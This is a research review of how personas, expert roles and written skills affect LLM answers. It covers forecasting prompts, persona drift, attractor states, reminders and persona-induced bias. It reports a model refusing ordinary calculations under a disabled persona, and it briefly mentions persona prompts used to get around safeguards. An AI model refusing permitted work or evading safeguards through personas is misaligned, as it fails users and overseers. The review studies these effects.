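So the agents couldn't match the benefit of expert instructions by writing their own. They may still have had the knowledge, because some agents never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. But Li and colleagues also found that some of the skills were wrong but confidently written. An agent that writes down a bad method and follows it can do worse than one that starts work without writing instructions first.

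Good instructions can also do harm. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced the agent's better default approach, or recommended software the agent couldn't debug. They suggest that every skill should state when it applies and offer a simpler alternative. A one-line lens is less likely to impose a heavy procedure.

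In practice, the agent also has to find the right skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from tests in which someone hand-picked the skill, whereas a working agent chooses from whatever is installed. It proposes comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and an automatically chosen skill on research tasks in materials science and biology. A person who picks a lens has a similar problem, because knowing whether a question needs an economist or an engineer takes some understanding of the question.

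*SkillsBench* had no condition in which the agent was just told to work as an expert in the field, without a written method. Adding one would show how much of the gain comes from the written method and how much could come from the expert label alone.

### Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between named methods and a role. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request with 37 prompts that added to it or changed it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B estimated the probabilities of 100 events, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The models' training data ended before the outcomes.

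They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. These are some of the changes from the plain request:

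| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Thinking in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Starting from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reasoning step by step | −0.011 |
| Listing pros and cons | −0.009 |
| The role of a superforecaster (short version) | −0.001 |
| A Fermi estimate | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Proposing, evaluating and selecting | +0.033 |

One prompt had the model first estimate the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then adjust for the details of the case. Another gave the model a short role as a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. The role had practically no effect, and a longer version in a second study changed the score by only −0.002.

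In the main analysis, only the two large losses were statistically significant. A simpler analysis also found significant gains for frequencies, base rates and a prompt called step-back, but it ignored that many forecasts shared the same questions and models. The two prompts about past or similar cases also lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 percentage points, which alone would improve the score if most of the events didn't happen. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned better.

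The losses are more interesting, because Bayesian reasoning is a sound method with a clear procedure. A forecaster starts with a probability and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. To see how large a loss of 0.030 is, suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$. The expected score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

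The second part is unavoidable. A forecaster whose probabilities were all exactly right would lose 0.030 by moving each one about 17 percentage points, since $0.17^2 \approx 0.03$.

The Bayesian prompt made forecasts more extreme, putting them an average of 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. That can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme, at 17.2 points, and slightly improved the score. A more likely problem is that the method needs numbers the model doesn't have. If the model makes up the likelihood of the evidence, the formula turns a guess into a confident forecast.

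The second study supports this explanation. It added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts. Only one, written by superforecasters, had a significant effect, and it worsened the score by 0.023. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and combine the results, so it also depended on estimates the model had to invent. A method prompt written by real experts can therefore do more harm than an expert role that has almost no effect.

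### Several lenses or several runs

Programmers import several libraries into one program without expecting them to weaken each other. Methods in a prompt don't combine so cleanly. Schoenegger and colleagues took the more promising forecasting prompts from their first study and combined them in the second. If the effects were independent, the changes should roughly add up:

| Combination | Sum of the separate changes | Measured change |
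|---|---|---|
| Base rate and step by step | −0.022 | 0.000 |
| Base rate and frequencies | −0.025 | −0.004 |
| Frequencies and step by step | −0.025 | −0.008 |
| Five methods from research on human judgment | −0.049 | −0.009 |

Every combination fell well short of the sum. The prompts may have interfered with each other, and base rates and frequencies also overlap. Luck may also have played a part, because the researchers had chosen the prompts that did best out of 37, and such winners tend to do worse when tested again. *SkillsBench* found a similar pattern with skills, where tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. However, these were different tasks, and those that need many skills may be harder.

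An alternative is multi-expert prompting, a technique from 2024 in which one model answers a question separately as several experts and then combines the answers. This might help only because the model gets several attempts, so the fair comparison is with several runs of a single prompt.

Repeated runs help when a model is usually right. If each run is right with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

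$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.6$ this gives 65%, but for $p = 0.4$ it gives 35%, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong less accurate. Lenses could help in such cases by leading to different mistakes, or to a consideration that never comes up with the plain prompt. Voting couldn't have helped in Jo's car wash experiment, where every plain run was wrong, but the expert role didn't help either.

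*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of lenses with repeated runs. In its system, a model chooses two lenses at each step. One comes from a set of four that direct attention to language, logic, other people's beliefs or the wider situation. The other comes from a set of six that tell the model what to do next, such as expose assumptions, propose an answer or check it. The model runs each lens as a separate request, reads both results, and then either picks another pair or gives its answer.

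They tested it on tasks from psychology experiments, with three Qwen3 models. Two other methods had the same number of requests. One took a majority vote among independent answers, and the other had the model reconsider its answer again and again. On this scale, 0 is random choice and 1 is human performance. The results are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Repeated revision | Lenses |
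|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging probabilities | 1.02 | 0.82 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| Exploring or exploiting options | 1.97 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 3.26 |
| Tracking changing rewards | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Planning two steps ahead | 0.00 | 0.96 | −2.16 | 2.67 |
| Learning from rewards | 0.95 | 0.02 | −0.06 | 1.88 |
| Taking risks | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The lenses scored highest on every task, though only barely on risk. With the smallest model, they came first on four of the six tasks. Javadov and colleagues conclude that matched compute can't replace the structure the lenses provide.

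But the number of requests is a poor measure of compute here. The single answers were only one or two tokens long. If the votes were equally short, 39 of them would total fewer than 80 tokens, while the lenses used about 9,000 per decision. The model therefore had almost no room to reason in the majority vote, and the table mostly compares answers given with reasoning to answers given without it.

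Qwen3's built-in thinking mode is a better comparison because it also writes thousands of tokens. The lenses beat it on four of seven tasks with the smallest and largest models, but on only two with the middle one. With the largest model, the lenses also used about 50% more tokens and cost 7.5 times as much. On problems from the high school competition that Ebouky and colleagues used, the smallest model solved 74.4% in thinking mode and 29.2% with the lenses, even though the lens version could run Python code.

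Qwen3-32B also used its lenses unevenly. It chose the logic lens for at least 85% of steps on every task, so there was little benefit in having a library of many lenses.

Javadov and colleagues also removed one lens at a time. The figures here are averages over four tasks, on a scale where 100 points is the gap between random choice and human performance. Removing the lens that exposes assumptions lowered the smallest model's average by 30 points and the largest model's by 15. Removing the lens that proposes an answer lowered them by 18 and 15. But removing any of the four lenses that direct attention changed the average by between −2 and +20 points, so the models mostly did as well or better without it. Javadov and colleagues conclude from a wider set of tasks that all the lenses contributed. These averages are also rough, because scores on single tasks changed by up to 100 points. Still,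 instructions to take a step appear to have mattered more than instructions to adopt an outlook.

None of these experiments combined academic disciplines, so they don't show whether combining the answers of an economist, an engineer and a sociologist would beat repeated runs of a plain prompt. A fair test would use the same number of tokens for both methods. For example, three lens answers of 800 tokens each and a 600-token merge total 3,000 tokens, as do four plain answers of 600 tokens each and a merge of the same length. People who don't know which method produced which merged answer could then count the relevant and correct considerations about the congestion charge in each.

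## How long an adopted viewpoint lasts

A lens may fade as more text follows it, either within one long response or over many exchanges. An assigned persona usually drifts towards the default assistant persona. The default may not last either, and because a model with no assigned persona starts there, any drift is away from it.

Experiments have found both kinds of drift over sessions, but most measured voice (tone, vocabulary and how the model talks about itself). None tracked whether an economics lens kept producing economic considerations. Researchers have barely measured drift within a single response.

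### Within one long response

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, came close to measuring it. They assigned personality traits, such as introverted, to 12 models, which then answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts. GPT-4o scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sentence scores, the response's internal consistency is

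$$IC = 1 - \frac{2\sigma}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. Suppose the persona is neither extroverted nor introverted, so that every sentence should score about 3. An essay of ten sentences that all score 3 has a consistency of 1. An essay with five sentences at 5 and five at 1 has the same average, but its $\sigma$ is 2 and its consistency is 0. How well a response matched its persona as a whole correlated with its internal consistency at only 0.40.

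However, the formula ignores sentence order. Five extroverted sentences followed by five introverted ones score the same as an essay that alternates between the two, although only the first pattern looks like drift. Personality is also closer to voice than to a way of solving problems.

To test whether a lens lasts, an experimenter could divide long answers about the congestion charge into quarters and count the economic considerations in each. The experimenter would also have to do this for answers written without the lens, because any essay may raise fewer new points near its end. Xu's experiment with professional roles gives some reason to expect a lens to last, since it suggested that a model keeps using the role's description as it writes. However, that experiment counted words typical of the role rather than considerations.

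### Asking the same questions again

Drift over a session is easier to measure, because an experimenter can ask the model the same questions at different times. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assign the persona and ask some probe questions before the conversation begins.
2. Start the conversation.
3. At a later turn, copy the session and ask the same questions in the copy.
4. Delete the copy, so that the questions can't affect the rest of the conversation.
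5. Convert the first and later answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how far apart they are.

The distance measure comes from Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, who adapted it from earlier work. The side copy is central to Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, who studied long coding sessions. If $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ the answer at turn $t$ and $E$ the conversion into numbers, then

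$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}), E(A^{(t)})\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If each answer were reduced to only two numbers, say (1, 0) for the first and (0.8, 0.6) for the later one, their cosine would be 0.8, so the drift would be 0.2.

The distance can be large even when the model has kept its persona. Luo and Laban simulated clients seeking emotional, legal or financial advice and probed their concerns, emotions and motivations. A client who starts out anxious and feels reassured after twenty messages should answer differently, and the formula would count that change as drift. The formula also gives no direction, so it can't distinguish a return to the default persona from a move towards some third character.

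Direct questions can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in persona while their behaviour in free conversation moved away from it. By analogy, a model might still call itself an economist after it has stopped considering incentives. A better test of a lens would be to ask a new policy question and compare the considerations in the answer with those from an equally long session without the lens.

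### Assigned personas fade towards the default

In an early result from 2024, Li and co-authors found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, as Ko and Geiping (2026) recount in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Li and co-authors suspected that attention decay was the cause. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the earlier tokens, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If a head divided its attention evenly, which real heads don't, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it when the text was 1,000 tokens long and 2% at 10,000.

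Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed assigned personas for much longer in *Persistent Personas?*. Their dialogues ran to more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat. Seven models played eight fictional characters. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In others, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and used the text before each cut as context for a fixed set of test questions, which serves the same purpose as a side copy.

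As the dialogues went on, the models got worse at matching the character's style, knowing its background and staying in character, and they declined more when the user made ordinary requests. Their answers to personality questions moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. This happened even though the longest dialogues fitted well within the models' context limits.

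The difference between the two kinds of dialogue suggests that length alone doesn't explain why personas fade. The persona selection theory offers another explanation, since a long run of ordinary replies about recipes is evidence for an ordinary assistant, while in-character interview answers are evidence for the character. But the personas also faded in the interviews, so attention decay may still contribute.

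As the personas faded during the interviews, the quality of the models' answers to general requests rose from below the no-persona baseline towards it. The fading would disappoint a user who wants the character, but it might benefit one who assigned the persona hoping for better answers.

These scores mostly measure voice. The knowledge score and the questions about the character's background or expertise come closer to measuring substance, and answers to those questions also got worse. But forgetting a fictional vampire's biography is different from no longer reasoning like an economist. An economics lens might last longer because each new question about the congestion charge prompts economic points, or its fading might be harder to notice.

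### When two models talk to each other

Some long conversations reach much the same state wherever they start. Researchers call this an attractor state. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 account of a "spiritual bliss" state in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other, so a small bias grows with every turn.

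Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model in favour and one against. When a model debated itself, its responses started out similar to those of other models, then moved towards regions typical of that model. This also happened when the prompt gave both sides a neutral role, so the model's own tendencies seem to matter more here than the assigned side.

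One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of the first model's own final responses, and Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separate regions. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads and $D$ is the distance between the centres, the score works out as

$$\frac{W_A + W_B + D^2}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A},$$

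which can't be less than 1. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and all but one of the models scored between 1.5 and 2.4. The plotted paths and the repeated runs, which ended in similar places, are better evidence.

Different models also changed each other's usual habits, some more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up traits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The two voices in a debate between an economist and an engineer will therefore probably become more alike. These results don't show that their arguments would also become more alike, because the distances come from representations of whole responses, which also reflect style.

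Luo and Laban found a more extreme failure, called echoing, in which one model takes over its partner's role, so that a client begins to sound like the adviser. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, human annotators found echoing in 82% of sampled conversations. The cause may be partly how software stores the history. The client's messages are its own output but the adviser's input, and a single shared transcript can make that difference unclear. Luo and Laban stored each message with its speaker's name, then labelled it "self" or "partner" according to which model was about to reply. The annotators then found no echoing in any pairing. Drift also fell, but not on every measure. For example, DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable change.

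### The default persona

Lu and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B keep their default persona in conversations of up to 15 turns with no system prompt. Other models played users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support or a discussion of AI's nature, with 100 conversations on each subject.

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's activations that they built much like a persona vector. They averaged the activations from the model's responses as its default assistant, then subtracted the average from responses in which it had fully adopted other roles. The further a response's activations lie along this direction, the more the model resembles its default assistant.

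The models drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In conversations about emotional problems or AI's nature, they moved well away from it. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where a response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. Practical questions and small, well-defined tasks kept a model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

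Ding and colleagues used much longer sessions, all donated by people who had worked with coding agents. The main one had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, a count that includes messages from both sides. At 12 points, they gave 23 models the preceding text and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3, with high scores for denying any preferences and low scores for simply choosing Python. As a control, the same models answered after meaningless filler text of the same length.

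The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. It was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

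Opus 4.1 didn't drift, but it scored low even after filler, so a small gap doesn't mean a model sounds like a typical assistant.

This experiment measured voice, and questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models that received them. The size of the gap also depends on which judge scores it. Across 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.17 with the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. The gap also varies widely among newer models. It was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

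The change in voice can still cause practical problems. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the coding sessions than after filler, and their answers were usually several times longer. The drift made no difference when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to produce an exact word or piece of code. Newer models often did well on strict formats even after a long session.

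### Why coding looked stable in one study and not in the other

Ding and colleagues' results count against session length as the main cause of the disagreement, although they describe their sessions, which ran for thousands of steps, as extending the 15-turn range that Lu and colleagues covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 had the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards.

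The studies also measured the models at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model was answering coding requests. Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding aside and asked about its tastes and experiences, which resembles the kind of message that Lu and colleagues found causes drift. A model could stay close to its default while it codes and depart from it when the subject changes. The coding text must also have contributed to the departure, because the models answered the same questions after filler.

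In the 15-turn conversations, each model wrote its own replies, but in the 23-model test, all the models read a session that Claude had written. Some may therefore have picked up Claude's way of talking instead of drifting on their own. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real one, which suggests that the models were responding to the kind of text rather than to a particular history.

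Both studies tested Qwen 3 32B, and the two measures gave conflicting results. The model stayed within the assistant range during coding conversations, yet it had a positive drift gap in all 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back towards the assistant end of the axis, its answers didn't become more assistant-like by the judge's score, so the axis and the judge may be measuring different things.

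Both findings can be true. Coding requests keep a model close to its default while it answers them, and a coding transcript can make some models talk about themselves more freely afterwards. Neither study shows that long sessions make a model's reasoning about code worse. Ding and colleagues tested four new programming tasks three times each and found no consistent effect, but they could easily have missed one with so few runs.

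### Reminders

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its persona. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54 points.

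Some conversations got a reminder at three fixed times. Others got one whenever the score had moved too far from its first value. The reminder was either two general sentences, the full persona description, or a new instruction in which another model said which behaviours to show more or less. The last column compares how fast the score fell once reminders could take effect:

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
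|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| General reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only after it drifted had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, perhaps because such reminders always come late. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since those conversations typically needed four or five. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing, and repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a general reminder, though the difference was not significant for strong or moderate ADHD taken separately.

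The 87% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of specific instructions. The model that wrote them had access to the score for each of the 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so its instructions could direct the student to show exactly what the judges would look for. An independent measure of the persona would show how much of the gain remains.

Part of a fall in score may also reflect natural changes in the conversation. A student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again, and judges who saw only the latest four turns may have missed the earlier mention. The ratings cover what the character says and does, not only its voice, but they don't test how it reasons.

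Each reminder had a brief effect. With the full persona on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. One likely reason is that Leins and colleagues removed each reminder from the conversation after a single reply.

A reminder that stays in the conversation can have a longer-lasting effect. In a short inserted exchange, Ding and colleagues told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and had it practise giving a one-line command. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 and was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal worked less well, and the effect faded.

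But this reminder nearly gave the model the answers to the test. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably not name the kind of code it finds most beautiful. Unrelated exchanges of the same form, such as a request to convert kilometres to metres, also raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. On four other strict formats, the reminder raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, and the unit conversions raised it to 89%. A short, disciplined exchange on any subject may therefore work as well as a reminder of the persona for keeping a model to a format.

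### Compaction, retraining and changes inside the model

Coding agents often compact a long session, replacing older messages with a summary to save space. Ding and colleagues found that compaction did not restore the default persona, even though it removed the text that had caused the drift. Across 169 compactions, the drift gap changed by an average of −0.03, too small to matter by the limit they had set in advance. This fits their finding that drift appears early and that almost any real coding text can produce it.

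An assigned lens faces a different risk, which is that the summary might leave out an instruction such as "from the standpoint of economics" if the user typed it in an early message. A lens in the system prompt should be safer, provided the software keeps that prompt intact. Ding and colleagues studied only the default persona, so their result doesn't establish what happens in either case.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can build a persona into the model's weights. In *Point of Order* (2025), Merrill and Srivastava fine-tuned three models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then had them simulate the participants. For each speaker, a classifier judged whether a simulated remark could have come from that person. The share that passed rose from 26% to 51% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 38% to 58% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 33% to 56%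 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

The effect on drift was less consistent. Merrill and Srivastava also measured how often a classifier could tell which participant was speaking, and compared the first and last tenths of each meeting:

| Model | Change without fine-tuning | Change with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 points | −5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4 points | −9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −10 points | +10 points |

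Fine-tuning improved stability in two models and reduced it in the third, and the margins of error are wide. The models received at most 1,024 tokens of the preceding discussion, so these meetings didn't test whether a persona lasts as the history grows. The classifiers identify people by how they talk and what they talk about, so their results provide little evidence of whether a simulated judge reasons like the real one.

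Other remedies change the computation while the model runs. Li and co-authors proposed split-softmax, which reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt. Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a lower limit $\tau$ on how far the activations $h$ lie along the Assistant Axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0).$$

If $v$ has length 1, the limit is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds $3v$ to raise the value to 5. Values above the limit stay the same. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around safeguards, without lowering overall benchmark performance. But capping holds a model near its default assistant persona, so it could weaken a persona that a user wants to keep.

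Both methods require access to the model's internals, and fine-tuning also requires training data. Someone who wants an economist's view throughout a session can more easily repeat the lens with each question, though none of these experiments tested that approach.

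## How a persona can distort an answer

A persona distorts an answer when it makes a change that the evidence in the question doesn't justify. Suppose a user supplies a report on a city's congestion charge, and the report found that traffic fell by 12% but buses ran no faster. An economics lens may give more space to traffic than to buses, which is a change of emphasis the user asked for. But if the answer claims that the buses sped up, the lens has distorted it. To check for distortion, the user can ask the same narrow question with and without the lens, such as whether the report found that buses ran faster. The answer should be no both times.

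A biased reading of the report is appropriate when the user asks how a party loyalist would read it, but it is a distortion when the user wants to know whether the charge worked. A recommendation also depends on values, so checking it for distortion means checking the facts it states and how certain it sounds.

By this definition, distortion includes the changes in benchmark scores caused by names and colours, the refusals by mismatched expert personas, the invented details in expert-persona answers and the caricatures of social groups.

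### Identities that make a model less accurate

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 19 personas on 24 sets of questions, in subjects from chemistry and law to programming. Each persona was defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics, none of which should affect whether an answer is right. The score for each persona on each set was the average of nine runs, three with each of three wordings of the persona prompt. The baseline was the persona "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

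The physically disabled and religious personas each scored more than 35% lower than the human persona on average. These percentages are relative, so a 35% loss would reduce a score of 60% to 39%. The religious persona scored 69% lower in college chemistry, and the physically disabled persona scored 64% lower in high school world history. The personas of a man, a woman and a white person had no significant loss overall.

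Many of the errors were refusals. In one reply, the model wrote that it couldn't do calculations because it was physically disabled. Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for the political, racial and gender personas. The gaps remained when Gupta and colleagues counted only questions that both personas in a pair had answered. On college maths, the Donald Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Barack Obama supporter persona. That is a striking case from a single run, so it probably overstates the usual gap. But wrong answers like these are more dangerous than refusals, because the user can't see that the persona caused them.

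When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, its answer rejected the stereotype. The persona selection theory would explain this by saying that a direct question gets an answer from the default assistant persona, which was trained to reject stereotypes, while a persona prompt calls up a character that may resemble the many stereotyped ones in the training text. Whatever the cause, asking a model about a stereotype is a poor test of whether the stereotype will affect its work.

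The prompts may have made the problem worse. One included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which could lead the model to guess what the person can't do. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the wording. On a programming benchmark, the gap between the Obama-supporter and Trump-supporter personas averaged 49% across the three prompts but was 72% with one of them.

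Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from two pairs of personas by adding instructions. Telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human had little or no effect. The last instruction even widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding relevant expertise to the persona worked much better, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. But this requires knowing the subject in advance, and the general instruction to "assume you are an expert in the subject" worked less well.

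Another remedy is to have the model answer first without the persona. This helped the two largest models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, but performance then often followed the persona's relevant attributes, such as education, less closely. The researchers attribute this to the first answer acting as an anchor. Adding a lens only in a second pass may therefore do less harm but also contribute less.

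### Do newer models still show this bias?

The evidence on newer models is encouraging but incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found bias in 80% of personas with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, in all of them with the November version, and in 42% with GPT-4-Turbo. They counted a persona as biased if it did significantly worse than the human persona on at least one of 24 sets of questions. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss, and the comparisons were independent, a persona would have about a 46% chance of at least one. Chance could therefore explain most of GPT-4-Turbo's 42%, depending on how strict the significance tests were. It can't explain the GPT-3.5 results, where the religious, atheist and physically disabled personas each did significantly worse on at least 20 of the 24 sets.

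In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) assigned personas of different races, genders and ages to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. Accuracy on science questions barely changed. But they didn't test disability or religion, which had caused the largest drops in accuracy in GPT-3.5, and all three models date from 2024. Whether the leading models of 2026 still lose accuracy with those personas is an open question.

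### Judging evidence by whether it suits the persona

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In an invented example, crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that tightened their gun laws and in 80 of the 100 that didn't. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities that tightened their laws, 67% compared with 80%, but the larger count makes the laws look effective. A supporter of the laws may stop at the count, while an opponent has a reason to work out the shares.

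The 2026 paper *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes how this could happen in a chain of written thoughts. It models a person whose first thought ties their political identity to the belief that gun control works. In later thoughts, the person finds reasons to dismiss the numbers. If a persona prompt supplies that first thought, a longer reasoning trace could make the answer more biased instead of correcting it.

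Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, cite an experiment by Dash and co-authors in which political personas judged evidence by its fit with their assigned identity. Yeste's team tested whether personas also respond to who is speaking. They removed the names of leaders and parties from 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left governing party, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the main centre-right party and Santiago Abascal of the radical right. The small open model gpt-oss-20b then judged each post under various personas, once with no author named and once attributed to each leader.

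The prompts described each persona's life and values but not its politics. In a separate request, the model placed each persona on a scale from left to right. The table shows how much adding a name changed support for the same text, on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support):

| Persona's position | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
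| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Most individual judgments stayed the same when a name appeared, but the changes tended to follow political lines. The effect is partly rational, since a promise may deserve less trust from one politician than another. Some pairings of name and post also made no sense, such as an opposition leader's name on a post written for the government.

The personas may be imitating partisans fairly accurately, since they ranked the leaders in the same order as left, centre and right respondents did on average in 48 Spanish surveys. That imitation still distorts the answer for a user who wants to know whether a post is correct. It was also out of date, as the model's knowledge ends in June 2024 and the order among right-wing respondents has matched the personas' in only 4 of 20 surveys since January 2025.

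A persona may also lead a model to favour the persona's side when applying a rule. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), left-wing and right-wing personas in two larger models were each more likely to flag hate speech against their own side. A smaller model instead flagged more under left-wing personas, whichever side the speech attacked.

### Balanced information and attempts to correct the bias

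Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested how personas respond to balanced information. They used a 2019 event at which 526 American voters answered questions, received briefings on five policy areas, discussed them and answered again. The models took on personas with the same party and 12 other attributes as each voter. They answered once without the briefing and once with it, and never saw their earlier answers. The table gives the average change on five questions about the other side, such as whether "those people" think clearly. The scale ran from 0 to 10, and a positive change means more hostility:

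| Respondents | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| The voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1's Democratic, Republican and independent personas all became more hostile, while the voters became less hostile. Wali and Tayyab conclude that models follow their own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing, and call this self-sycophancy.

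The experiment is better evidence of unrealistic answers than of motivated reasoning. The prompts allowed only a number, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. Unlike the models, the voters also had discussions with one another and heard from competing experts. And when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Compared with this irrelevant text, the policy briefing raised hostility by 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by 0.61 in Gemini. Adding any text at all accounted for more than half of Gemini's drop in hostility after the briefing.

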